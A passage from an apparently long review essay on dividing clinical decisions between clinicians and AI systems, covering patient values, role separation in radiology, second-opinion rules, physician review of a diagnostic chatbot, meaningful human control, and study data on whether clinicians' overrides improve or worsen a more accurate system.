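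Another difficulty is that *B* has to come from the clinician's *deciding*. After software has chosen the drug, a physician can still comfort a patient, explain the diagnosis and notice that the patient is lonely, so much of what the AMA calls human connection would remain. To defend adjunctive use for every decision, the associations need a benefit that is lost when the clinician no longer makes the decision, and the patient's values may provide one.

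### Whose ranking of outcomes

A patient might have to choose between two cancer treatments. One gives her 14 months on average, with constant nausea and weekly hospital visits. The other gives her 11 months, mostly at home and feeling fairly well. A system that ranks treatments by survival will recommend the first. But if a month on the harsher treatment is worth less to her than about 79% of a month on the milder one (11 divided by 14), the second is better for her, and the system will have recommended the wrong treatment even if all its medical facts are right.

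The ethicist Rosalind McDougall raised this problem in 2019, using the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments. Any such ranking depends on a view about which outcomes matter most. She argued that if developers fix that view in advance and nobody mentions it, medicine could slide back towards paternalism, with a computer instead of a doctor deciding what is best for the patient. She called for "value-flexible" systems that respond to each patient's goals.

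Patients' preferences also affect the accuracy figures. If researchers score decisions by survival, they will mark a physician wrong for helping this patient choose the milder treatment. In the earlier example, if 20 of the assisted clinicians' 100 "errors" were choices like hers, the system's advantage would disappear. The problem is smaller for diagnosis, because a patient's preferences don't affect whether she has pneumonia, though they do affect how many tests she should have.

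UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarizes a commentary that develops the argument further, by Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks. But they argue that managing an illness means choosing which risks a particular patient should take, and that "deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine". Trials leave out many patients with several diseases, and their endpoints may not be what a patient cares about.

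The obvious reply is that a system could ask this patient how she feels about nausea and hospital visits, explain what other patients have found hardest, and rank the treatments again. It has time to do this with every patient, while a busy oncologist may guess what a patient prefers. McDougall herself thought well-designed AI could help patients reflect on their values. Her argument counts against systems with hidden, fixed rankings, but human physicians have such rankings too.

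Patients often don't know what they want until they have talked it through, and some change their minds after the first week of treatment, so just asking them may not be enough. A language model can also hold that conversation and repeat it a week later, but the clinic needs to know whether the patient's answers change the recommendation. The clinic could test this by giving the system the same case with opposite preferences. If the ranking of treatments stays the same when it should change, a clinician ought to make that decision.

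Parsons and Rodman, both physicians, believe that a clinician who must answer for the result "weighs options differently than a system with nothing to lose", and that one who expects to see the patient again will consider their relationship. This is plausible, but having something to lose can also distort decisions. Physicians who fear a lawsuit may order scans that protect them more than the patient. Parsons and Rodman offer no figures on whether a personal stake improves decisions overall.

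### Three reasons for wanting the final say

In a survey by Sermo, an online network for doctors, 99% of respondents said that physicians should retain final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, and none wanted AI to manage routine decisions without oversight. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports these results but does not give the number of respondents. The survey also can't show whether they were thinking of their patients or of themselves.

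*Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me* (Van Cauwenberge, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) analysed interviews with 24 physicians at Ghent University Hospital in Belgium. The physicians thought aloud as they sorted 30 descriptions of what a hypothetical system might do, such as blocking a prescription or interpreting a scan. Most would give software a good deal of work, especially administration, but almost all wanted a physician to keep final responsibility. The researchers divided the physicians' reasons for this into three kinds.

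Some physicians simply wanted control. "I always want to do what I want," one said. Others needed to understand a recommendation before they would follow it, and were more willing to accept it if the system gave them enough information. A third group appealed to their professional autonomy and believed the choice should be the physician's. These groups overlapped, as the physician who didn't want the system "to order me around" could belong to the first or the third.

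Physicians' wish for control is not in itself a reason for patients to want a physician in charge, though it may affect patients indirectly if physicians who feel like button-pushers leave the profession. Van Cauwenberge and colleagues suggest seeing the matter partly as a labour dispute, in which physicians are defending their economic interests and sense of vocation. Those interests are legitimate, but a hospital can respond to them without letting physicians overrule a more accurate system.

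Physicians' need to understand recommendations is a better reason to keep the system as an aid. A physician who knows why the system recommends a drug can explain it to the patient, and she may notice that the system relied on an outdated test result. But patients benefit only if she catches more errors this way. The Ghent researchers found that feeling in charge mattered more to the physicians than how much control they actually had, and a reassuring explanation could give them that feeling without giving them more control.

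Professional autonomy depends on the good of other people, though it sounds like the weightiest of the three. Funer and Wiesing (2024), in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, compare it with a patient's autonomy. A patient may refuse treatment for a bad reason or for none, because it is her life, but a physician has discretion only because general rules can't fit every patient and someone has to adapt them. If another method serves patients better, the medical profession may limit that discretion. They conclude that a physician has no right to ignore a system that demonstrably improves decisions for patients, though she may reject a recommendation if she has arguments that it is wrong for a particular patient.

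The Ghent physicians' views fit this surprisingly well, although they had little experience with such systems and spoke before language models reached most clinics. They almost never mentioned patient autonomy or other ethical principles. Yet many preferred a system that they could overrule only if they gave a reason. One physician thought the requirement would stop colleagues from making unsafe decisions. At the refill clinic, a nurse could still block any lisinopril renewal, but she would have to record the information the software lacked. Acceptable reasons would include a pregnancy or a patient's decision to change drugs rather than live with the cough.

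## The case for dividing decisions between clinician and system

A third group thinks that removing clinicians and assisting them are only two of many possible arrangements, that something in between is often better, and that the right choice depends on the task, the case and the evidence. For example, a refill clinic might have software renew lisinopril and let a nurse stop a renewal only by recording what the software lacked. The nurse would have less freedom than the medical associations want for physicians, but more than is safe according to the JAMA essay.

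To describe how it divides decisions between clinicians and a system, a hospital has to say which cases the system handles, which steps it performs, who gives an opinion first, and who prevails when they disagree. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) mention an unusual arrangement in India, where a chatbot answers questions from community health workers, who have only a few weeks of training. When it can't answer a question, nurse-midwives vote on a reply, and their replies improve the chatbot's knowledge base.

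### Separate roles in radiology

Two prominent defenders of this view are Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and Eric Topol, the cardiologist who called the JAMA essay's claim unproven. In a July 2025 editorial in the journal Radiology, they argued for "role separation". Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'* quotes their definition, which gives AI and radiologists "complementary yet separate responsibilities". RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, from the Radiological Society of North America, summarizes their three models:

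- **AI first.** The system prepares the case, for example by gathering the relevant history from the patient's records, and the radiologist interprets the scan.
- **Doctor first.** The radiologist reads the scan, then the system writes the report and suggests follow-up.
- **Case allocation.** The system handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest, depending on how complex and clear each case is.

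A hospital can divide work between clinicians and AI in more than one way. A trauma centre might have AI go first on chest X-rays overnight but have doctors go first when it is teaching residents. Rajpurkar wants departments to decide when to use each approach instead of choosing one for every situation.

His main reason is that radiologists don't know when to trust the software. He told Radiology Today that they show both automation bias and algorithm aversion, so the usual arrangement, in which the radiologist and the software read the same scan, often disappoints. A 2026 review, *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, adds that radiologists and software make partly different errors. Radiologists miss things when they are tired or distracted, while software makes mistakes when images are of an unfamiliar kind or it lacks context.

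But because radiologists and the system make partly different errors, there is also a case for having both read every scan, since each could catch what the other misses. If the system clears a scan alone, no radiologist will see a tumour it missed. Separate roles are better only if the hospital allocates cases well, or if radiologists use the system's advice so badly that a second look does more harm than good. Weak results for assistance don't show that either condition holds, and Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes to test their models for separating roles.

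### A third opinion when clinician and system disagree

The ethicists Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, have a more specific proposal for diagnosis:

1. The physician in charge examines the evidence and makes a diagnosis.
2. The system makes its own diagnosis from the same evidence.
3. If the two match, the diagnosis stands.
4. If they conflict, a second physician gives an opinion. The two physicians discuss their reasons, and the one in charge settles the diagnosis.

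They argue that the second physician is necessary because people resolve disagreements by exchanging reasons, which a system can't do. They compare the system to an excellent colleague who disagrees with a diagnosis and dies before she can explain why. In their view, the physician in charge may not simply adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because she can no longer take responsibility for it. A patient might not agree if the colleague had been right much more often than the physician. The argument is also weaker now that a language model can give reasons and answer objections, although its stated reasons may not be what produced its answer.

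Kempt and Nagel are mainly concerned with responsibility, but their rule could also improve accuracy. Take the clinician from the earlier example, who errs in 15% of cases, and the system that errs in 8%. Suppose that every decision is a yes or a no, and that the two err independently. Among 1,000 patients, both are wrong about 12, and nobody looks at those again. They disagree about 206. If the second physician gets a share *q* of the disputed cases wrong, the total number of errors is

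12 + 206*q*.

The system alone makes 80 errors, so the rule produces fewer only if *q* is less than about a third. A second physician who errs in 15% of the disputed cases would bring the total down to 43. But disputed cases are probably harder than average, and two physicians with similar training may make the same mistakes.

The rule requires 1,206 opinions from physicians for 1,000 patients. It therefore saves work only where two physicians would otherwise judge every case, as in German breast screening. Kempt and Nagel accept that it wouldn't relieve a shortage of doctors. Where there are no doctors, they think the need for care outweighs their worries about responsibility.

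In their commentary *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand (2022) object that agreement needs as much justification as disagreement. A physician and a system can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by coincidence. If agreement also calls for another physician's opinion, the software makes diagnosis slower than before. They are right that agreement doesn't prove a diagnosis correct. In the example, however, only 12 of the 794 agreed cases (about 1.5%) are wrong, and finding them this way would take 794 more opinions. The objection is stronger if the physician and the system tend to miss the same things, because more errors will then be hidden among the agreed cases.

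When a physician and an AI system disagree, there may be no time for a third opinion. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding from the gut. The system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the physician would rather monitor the patient without treatment. Treatment works only if it starts promptly, and a second physician might propose yet another drug. The physician in charge could instead let the system's advice shift her view and choose a short course of blood thinners, which carries a lower risk of bleeding. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that a disagreement can be useful even if nobody establishes who was right. This seems true of treatments that can be adjusted by degree. It is less helpful when the question is whether a patient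 has cancer, and a compromise can also be worse than both of the original plans.

### Disagreements worth having

A clinic also needs to know which conflicts deserve this much attention. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, describe a physician who uses a system to help detect breast cancer in three patients. She writes down the wrong treatment history for the first, and her mistake causes the system's answer to conflict with hers. The second patient reports no symptoms, but the system malfunctions, misreading the images and reporting late-stage cancer. In both cases one side has erred, and the clinic should follow the other. In the third patient, the system finds early cancer and the physician doesn't, although neither has made an identifiable error.

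Only the third conflict can be a "meaningful disagreement", and only if the physician can see how the evidence could support the system's answer, takes that answer seriously, and has a reason if she rejects it. She must also be free to break the tie, which includes a "prerogative to be wrong".

However, a physician often can't tell at the time which kind of conflict she is facing. The system may have detected a faint tumour in the third patient, or it may have malfunctioned again. The distinction is more useful afterwards, when a clinic can sort past conflicts by kind and decide whether to fix the records, the software or neither. The prerogative to be wrong also becomes harder to defend as systems improve, because the patient bears the consequences. Requiring a reason for each override, as many of the Ghent physicians preferred, would limit the harm.

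### A physician who reviews the system's work later

Google's researchers have tried a design in which the system goes first. Vedadi and colleagues modified AMIE, the company's system for talking with patients, to keep it from giving anyone a diagnosis or treatment advice directly. The modified version works in three steps:

1. The system questions the patient by text chat. A separate program screens each message and rewrites any that contain advice for that patient.
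2. The system writes a clinical note with the history, the likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
3. A physician later reads the note, checks it against the transcript if she wishes, and edits it. She then sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The researchers call this asynchronous oversight because the physician doesn't have to be available while the patient is chatting. Live oversight is more demanding. At the telehealth company Alan, a general practitioner must rate every reply from the chat agent Mo within 15 minutes.

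To test the design, actors played patients in 60 scenarios, repeating each one with the system, an early-career physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like the system, the clinicians had to withhold advice and write a note. Twenty experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them, and other physicians judged the results. By an automated score, the system ranked the right diagnosis first in 82% of scenarios, compared with 63% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53% for the early-career physicians. Reviewing the system's work took about 40% less time than physicians had needed for a full text consultation in an earlier study. The comparison probably underestimates the clinicians, who had no practice taking a history by text while withholding their conclusions.

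The physicians' edits improved the system's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Their edits to the early-career physicians' notes improved the diagnoses in 12. We would expect this from the formula for joint performance when the draft is better. The reviewers did improve the system's follow-up plans and consistently corrected details it had invented. Vedadi and colleagues point out that the reviewers had no training for the task and that the judges may have disagreed with them about what a good note looks like.

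Another likely reason is that the reviewers had no information that the system lacked. They read the transcript of its conversation with the patient but couldn't contact the patient themselves, and some later complained about this. A clinician who meets the patient has more to add. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 real patients at a Boston clinic chatted with a version of AMIE up to five days before an urgent care visit. Their clinicians received the transcript and a list of possible diagnoses, then saw the patients as usual. Evaluators who didn't know which diagnoses and treatment plans came from the system rated its diagnoses about as good as the clinicians' and its plans similarly safe, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

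The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chats led to better visits. A physician also watched every chat live and could stop it. No physician had to stop one, but this arrangement would use more physician time than it saved.

### What meaningful control requires

Ethicists and regulators often demand "meaningful human control" of medical AI, a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop* argues that these demands leave unclear what the human is supposed to do. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven made the phrase more specific by proposing two conditions, tracking and tracing.

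Tracking means that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people involved. Software that keeps renewing lisinopril after a patient reports a pregnancy fails this condition, even if a nurse signs every renewal. Tracing means that we can follow an outcome back to at least one person who designed or used the system, understands what it can do, and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects. A nurse's signature doesn't provide this if nobody has told her that the software ignores handwritten notes.

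Neither condition requires a clinician to approve each case. A system that decides alone could meet both if it responds to what matters for patients and if a physician who understands its limits is accountable for it. But the conditions help explain why meaningful involvement requires information, time, skill and authority. A clinician can't help with tracking unless she has information the system lacks and time to use it, and we can't trace a decision to her if she lacks skill or authority. We should add a fifth requirement, a record of improving outcomes, because a clinician can meet the other four and still make decisions worse.

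Suppose that a clinician signs 200 of a system's drafts an hour.

| Requirement | How a clinic can check it | The clinician who signs 200 drafts an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Information the system lacks | List what she learns that the software never receives | None, if she sees only the draft and the record |
| Time | Compare her time per case with the time a careful check takes | Has 18 seconds per draft on average |
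| Skill | Give her past cases without the system's answer | May be excellent, but her speed doesn't show it |
| Authority | See what happens when she rejects a draft | Can reject drafts, but may miss her quota if she does |
| Record of improvement | Ask reviewers to compare her changes with the original drafts, without knowing which is which | Unknown until someone looks |

She probably fails, but an average of 18 seconds per draft doesn't prove it. If she spends 5 seconds on each of 180 routine drafts, she has 45 minutes left for the other 20, or more than two minutes each, which could be enough to check a potassium level and ring a patient. If the software picks out those 20 for her, the arrangement is really deferral, and her signature on the other 180 adds very little.

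A record of the changes a clinician makes would be more informative than her pace. Suppose she signs 20,000 drafts in a month and changes 100, and reviewers find that 70 of the changes helped and 30 did harm. She is useful despite her pace, unless the harmful changes were much more serious than the helpful ones. If she changes none, either the drafts were all fine or she has stopped reading them. The clinic can find out which by having someone else carefully check a sample of the drafts she left unchanged.

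The physicians who reviewed AMIE's notes had authority and a median of 12 years' experience, but they had no independent information and no record of improving the diagnoses. Calling the patient might have helped them more than additional expertise. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop* recommends treating patients as partners in interpreting a system's output. A nurse who asks a patient about a new cough may contribute more than a specialist who rereads the transcript.

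A record of how much a clinician's checks help is hardest to obtain when errors are rare and grave. She might prevent one death in five years of checks that otherwise change nothing, so a clinic shouldn't dismiss her after a month in which she catches no errors.

### Whether a middle position can last

Even a good way of dividing decisions between clinician and system may not last. The objection is that no middle position is stable, because cost and habit push each one towards rubber-stamping or full automation.

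Suppose a nurse takes a minute to review each draft and finds one harmful error in every 500. Each catch takes a little over eight hours of her time. If the software improves until harmful errors are ten times rarer, each catch takes more than 80 hours, and her manager will be tempted to raise her quota. Meanwhile, she learns from seeing hundreds of correct drafts in a row that there is little to find.

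Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, argue that this already happens with software that companies sell as decision support. Clinicians under pressure to see more patients use it for "decision substitution". Experts are also susceptible, because complacency is partly a carelessness learned from experience. Kempt and colleagues expect pressure on physicians to "let the machine go first" and then adjust their own diagnosis to match, until they only confirm or deny what it proposes. Both papers offer arguments instead of measurements of drift. But the high approval rate for Mayo Clinic refill requests that had failed a check suggests how easily a review can become a formality.

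One reply is that hospitals can control the order of work. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), a blog post about their proposal, Kempt and Nagel suggest a "merely reactive" system, which would respond only after the physician has made her own diagnosis, so she couldn't copy its answer. Some clinicians choose this order themselves. In the Danish hospitals that INSEAD Knowledge describes, clinicians often made their own assessment before consulting the software because they wanted to feel that they were still in control. One radiology department encouraged them to note where they and the software differed and to discuss the patterns together, which gives clinicians a reason to keep looking for themselves. These practices don't remove the pressure to cut costs, though, since the physician does as much work as before.

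Separate roles deal with cost better than routine sign-off does. If software renews 180 prescriptions alone and a nurse decides the other 20, she has time for each one, and there is no routine signature that could become a formality. Rajpurkar told RSNA that clear separation breaks the cycle in which radiologists are afraid to trust AI but too reliant to ignore it. A manager could still save money by sending the nurse 10 cases instead of 20. A clinic could guard against this by requiring someone who doesn't control the budget to check how the software performs on the cases that would move before approving any change.

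Medicine also has long experience with intermediate arrangements. Vedadi and colleagues report that American nurse practitioners work independently in some places, under a written agreement with a physician in others, and under closer supervision elsewhere. Supervision costs money here too, yet these arrangements have coexisted for decades because laws and professional rules maintain them. Many states have dropped the requirement for a supervising physician, but legislators did so openly, after public argument. A regulator could likewise extend a system's autonomy in stages.

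Moving towards autonomous use isn't always a loss. If a clinician's record shows that her review adds nothing, ending it frees her for patients who need her. The danger is that she keeps signing prescriptions she no longer reviews. Patients then believe that someone has checked their prescriptions, the clinician answers for decisions she didn't really make, and the software acts alone without having passed the tests that should be required for autonomous use. A clinic that repeats the five checks every year would notice this, and could either give the clinician enough time to review again or seek approval to run the software without her.

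## Does a clinician's veto improve a system that is already more accurate?

A veto changes the outcome only in the cases where a clinician uses it. Suppose that a system is right in a share *a* of all cases and that the clinician overrides it in a share *d*. In the overridden cases, the system would have been right with probability *p*, and the clinician is right with probability *q*. Her overrides discard *dp* right answers and supply *dq* new ones, so joint accuracy is

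*a* + *d*(*q* − *p*).

The veto helps only if *q* is greater than *p*, whatever the averages over all cases.

### Two clinicians, or one clinician under two rules

In a hypothetical example, software handling lisinopril requests can renew the drug, change the dose, order a test or refer the patient, and it chooses correctly for 900 of 1,000 patients (*a* = 0.90). One clinician overrides it for 200 of them. The software's choice is right for 150 of these (*p* = 0.75) and hers is right for 40 (*q* = 0.20), so joint accuracy falls to 0.79. A second clinician overrides it for 50 patients. The software's choice is right for 15 of these (*p* = 0.30) and hers is right for 30 (*q* = 0.60), so joint accuracy rises to 0.915.

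The two clinicians could be the same person. Suppose that in 50 of her 200 overrides the first clinician knew something the software didn't, such as a pregnancy, and that these overrides went as well as the second clinician's. In the other 150 she simply disagreed. By subtraction, the software would have been right in 135 of those 150 cases, or 90%, which is its average for all patients. Her disagreement therefore didn't help identify the cases where the software was wrong. If the clinic let her override only when she could name the missing fact, accuracy would rise from 79% to 91.5%. Meehl's rule about broken legs has the same effect.

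When a decision is a plain yes or no, either the clinician or the system must be right, so *q* is 1 − *p* and the veto helps only if the clinician is right in more than half of her overrides. If the system errs in 10% of cases, she has to find cases in which it errs more than five times as often as usual. That multiple rises to 50 for a system that errs in 1% of cases, and to 500 at the 99.9% accuracy that Emanuel imagines. Learning of a pregnancy can raise the chance of an error that much, but a vague unease about the patient probably can't.

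### Overrides in seven clinical studies

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a version of this condition. If the system is more accurate than the clinician on average, and she never changes an answer they both reached, the pair is more accurate than the system alone exactly when most of her overrides are right. The paper also reanalyses seven studies in which clinicians first answered alone, then saw the system's answer and gave a final one. The counts show how often the final answer corrected the system's mistake and how often it replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

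| Task | Clinicians alone | System alone | Mistakes repaired | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat patterns on ECG | 59% | 70% | 72 | 102 | 66% |
| Bleeding risk on bowel video | 73% | 83% | 414 | 702 | 78% |
| Knee lesions on MRI | 76% | 80% | 203 | 249 | 77% |
| Inflammation on capsule video | 78% | 81% | 339 | 360 | 80% |
| Spinal fractures on X-ray | 79% | 78% | 55 | 25 | 88% |
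| Ulcerative colitis activity | 83% | 80% | 546 | 360 | 84% |
| Colorectal lesions on video | 77% | 73% | 1,199 | 424 | 80% |

The veto did net harm in all four tasks where the system was more accurate and helped in all three where clinicians were more accurate. For knee scans, the radiologists' final answer differed from the system's in about 29% of cases, and the system was right in 55% of those.

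This supports the argument for letting the system decide, though less strongly than four out of four suggests. The result for capsule video is nearly even and could be chance. Five of the seven studies simulated the AI, and only those on spinal fractures and colorectal lesions used real software. Clinicians also did better with the system than without it in every row, as supporters of adjunctive use would expect.

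### What larger collections of experiments found

The JAMA essay bases its general claim about people and AI on a larger set of experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most of these experiments tested something like a veto.

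The team expressed the differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat either alone by 0.46 when people were more accurate than the AI, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 when the AI was more accurate.

One experiment in the collection shows both patterns. It gave the same kind of participants two tasks, with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate and people with the AI were 69% accurate, so people made the AI's results worse. On identifying birds, people alone were 81% accurate and people with the AI were 90% accurate, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at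 judging when to trust the AI. That would explain why average accuracy predicts the effect of a veto fairly well, even though it isn't part of the condition itself.

Only a minority of these experiments were in medicine, and many of the others used students or people recruited online, who had no professional knowledge to add.

The result also depended on the kind of task. When people chose between fixed options or gave a number, the combination did worse than the better partner by 0.27. When they created something, such as a text or an image, it did better by 0.19, although this rested on 34 comparisons and could be chance. Most diagnoses and prescriptions are tasks of the first kind, while writing a discharge letter is closer to the second. Even among choices, results varied a good deal. The combination beat both the person and the AI in 140 of 315 comparisons of accuracy (44%).

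A 2025 review by Liu and colleagues covered 52 studies, all from health care. Medical Economics quotes its finding that teams of physicians and AI "neither outperformed medical AI alone" nor beat the better of the two. The JAMA essay cites this finding in support of its own claim, but the finding is weaker than the claim. If a team does no better than the system alone, the physician's review wastes her time but doesn't harm patients. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, which summarises the same review, adds that AI generally improved clinicians' performance. Teams also did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other.

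Most of the AI in the 2024 meta-analysis predates modern language models, so the same team repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched the literature, read the papers and extracted the numbers, and by October 2026 the analysis included 420 papers from many fields. People with generative AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because few researchers had tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. Even so, the result is strikingly similar to the 2024 one, given that the two collections of papers hardly overlap.

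There is much less evidence to pool on clinicians using language models. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible studies, only two of which could be combined to estimate diagnostic accuracy. The combined estimate was compatible with anything from a large loss to a very large gain. In studies that also tested the model alone, adding a clinician didn't always improve on its performance.

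### Physicians working with language models

Goh and colleagues' 2024 trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, has become the standard example of a physician worsening an AI system's performance. GPT-4 alone scored far higher than physicians who could use it, and those physicians scored barely higher than physicians without it. The trial used six written cases, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that the true effect on physicians' scores could be anywhere from a 4-point loss to an 8-point gain.

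But the trial didn't test a veto, because physicians could question GPT-4 but weren't shown its complete answer to each case and asked to accept or replace it. Some may have rejected a correct diagnosis, and others may never have asked a question that would have produced one. The researchers suggested both explanations, along with physicians' attachment to their first ideas, but didn't test any of them. A physician who overrides good answers may need less freedom to do so, while one who asks bad questions needs a system that works through the case unprompted.

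Later trials found smaller losses. In 2025 the same group published *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, in which 92 physicians decided what to do next for patients in five written cases. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* gives the scores as 36% for physicians with their usual references, 43% for those who also had GPT-4, and 44% for GPT-4 alone, so physicians with GPT-4 gained nearly all of the system's advantage. Internists gained about half of the advantage in a trial that used a Google model and the journal puzzles described earlier. They listed the right diagnosis among their first ten in 44% of cases unaided and 52% with the model, compared with 59% for the model alone.

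*From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 randomised trial with 70 clinicians, tested a design that doesn't depend on clinicians asking good questions. The clinician and a customised version of GPT-4 each assessed the case, then the system summarised where they agreed and disagreed and commented on both views. Clinicians scored about 85% when they saw the system's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, which was not a clear difference. Those with conventional references scored 75%. The system alone scored 90%, not significantly more than either group working with it.

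So better design can recover much of what physicians lost in the 2024 trial. But physicians using the system did not clearly outperform the system by itself in any of these four trials, as they would have to for a veto to be worth keeping on accuracy alone.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have since largely replaced GPT-4 for difficult cases. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes 2026 experiments with one of the first, OpenAI's o1. At triage, the model gave an exact or very close diagnosis for 67% of 76 real emergency patients, compared with 55% for physicians. The experiments tested the model alone, so they don't show what effect physicians' overrides would have had. A more accurate model leaves physicians fewer mistakes to correct, but its explanations may also be better, which could help them recognize when not to override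 it.

### Why clinicians hold on to wrong answers

The JAMA essay attributes much of the loss to algorithm aversion. According to Medical Economics, the essay reports that about 75% of studies on the subject find that people distrust and override algorithms even after learning the algorithms are more accurate, and highly trained experts do so most.

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this tendency "algorithm aversion" in 2015. They asked people to forecast outcomes, such as how well business students would do, and to choose whether to bet on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. People who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even when they had also seen it do better than they did. They seemed to forgive human mistakes more easily than the model's.

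In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that ordinary people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. But professional forecasters in the same research discounted the advice and became less accurate as a result, and clinicians may do the same.

The radiologists in the knee study may have been reluctant to change their answers in general, rather than distrustful of software in particular. They kept their first answer in 202 of 223 cases (91%) when it was right and the system was wrong, but also in 238 of 284 cases (84%) when it was wrong and the system was right. They stuck to it almost regardless of who was right, and people often treat advice from colleagues the same way. Campagner and colleagues attribute results like this to a "dominance trap", in which a strong system discourages people from correcting it, but these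 radiologists don't look discouraged.

If automation bias leads a clinician to accept everything the system recommends, *d* is zero and joint accuracy equals the system's. Her review is useless, and the system's mistakes reach patients, but she hasn't made the results worse. A veto can lower accuracy below the system's own only through overrides. So where the system really is more accurate, excessive distrust threatens joint performance more directly than automation bias does, although automation bias gets more attention.

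One possible remedy is to limit the size of the override. In further experiments published in 2018, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A clinic might let clinicians move a recommended dose one step up or down freely, but ask them to record a reason before making any larger change. This would preserve some control while limiting the harm from a bad adjustment, although it can't help with yes-or-no decisions such as whether a tumour is present.

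### Two mistakes in weighing evidence

Clinicians can also misuse advice when they do have something to add. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, using an experiment with professional radiologists that they first reported in 2023. Rajpurkar, who later proposed separate roles for radiologists and AI, co-wrote the paper. The radiologists estimated how likely various findings were on chest X-rays, sometimes from the image alone and sometimes with the AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history, or both.

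The patient's history made radiologists more accurate, so they could make good use of information that the AI lacked. The AI's estimates didn't improve their accuracy on average. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to radiologists giving the estimates too little weight and treating them as independent of what they had already seen.

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI has detected a pattern that she missed, and its output should multiply the odds by 9, giving 9 to 4, or 69%. If she multiplies them by only 3, she gets 3 to 4, or 43%, and may send home a patient who probably has pneumonia.

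Suppose instead that she has noticed a faint shadow, which multiplies her original odds by 4 and brings the chance to 50%. The AI flags the image because of the same shadow, so its flag adds no new evidence and she should stay at 50%. If she counts the flag as separate evidence and multiplies by 4 again, she wrongly reaches 80%.

The first error makes a radiologist too slow to change her mind when the AI disagrees, and the second makes her too confident when it agrees. Telling her to trust the AI more would help with the first but could worsen the second. She would need to know what the AI's estimate was based on and how often it is wrong on images like the one she is reading.

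Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, hospitals should usually give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist assisted by AI. This approach requires some form of deferral and is hard to reconcile with the JAMA essay's view that radiologists and AI work best together. Even when an AI tool is no better than radiologists overall, it can fail to help them if they combine its answers with their own badly.

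### What a clinician with a patient could add

In most of the trials with language models, physicians read the same written case as the system and had no patient to question or examine. They could rarely discover a decisive fact that the system lacked, so their overrides had to rest on better reasoning about the same facts, which is where a more accurate system is hardest to beat. These trials probably understate what physicians can contribute when they have met the patient. But they may overstate it in another way, because physicians in a trial are not trying to clear a full inbox.

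Vaccaro and colleagues describe a small experiment that used physical therapists' knowledge without giving them a veto. The therapists reviewed the system's analysis of a patient and indicated which features of the patient's condition mattered. The system then produced a new assessment. Therapists alone were right 75% of the time, the system alone 87%, and the system with their input 93%. In the lisinopril clinic, a nurse who learns of a pregnancy could enter it and run the software again. The software would take her information into account, and she wouldn't have to judge how much weight it deserved against everything else in the record. If the software still renewed the drug, she would have found a fault that justified an override.

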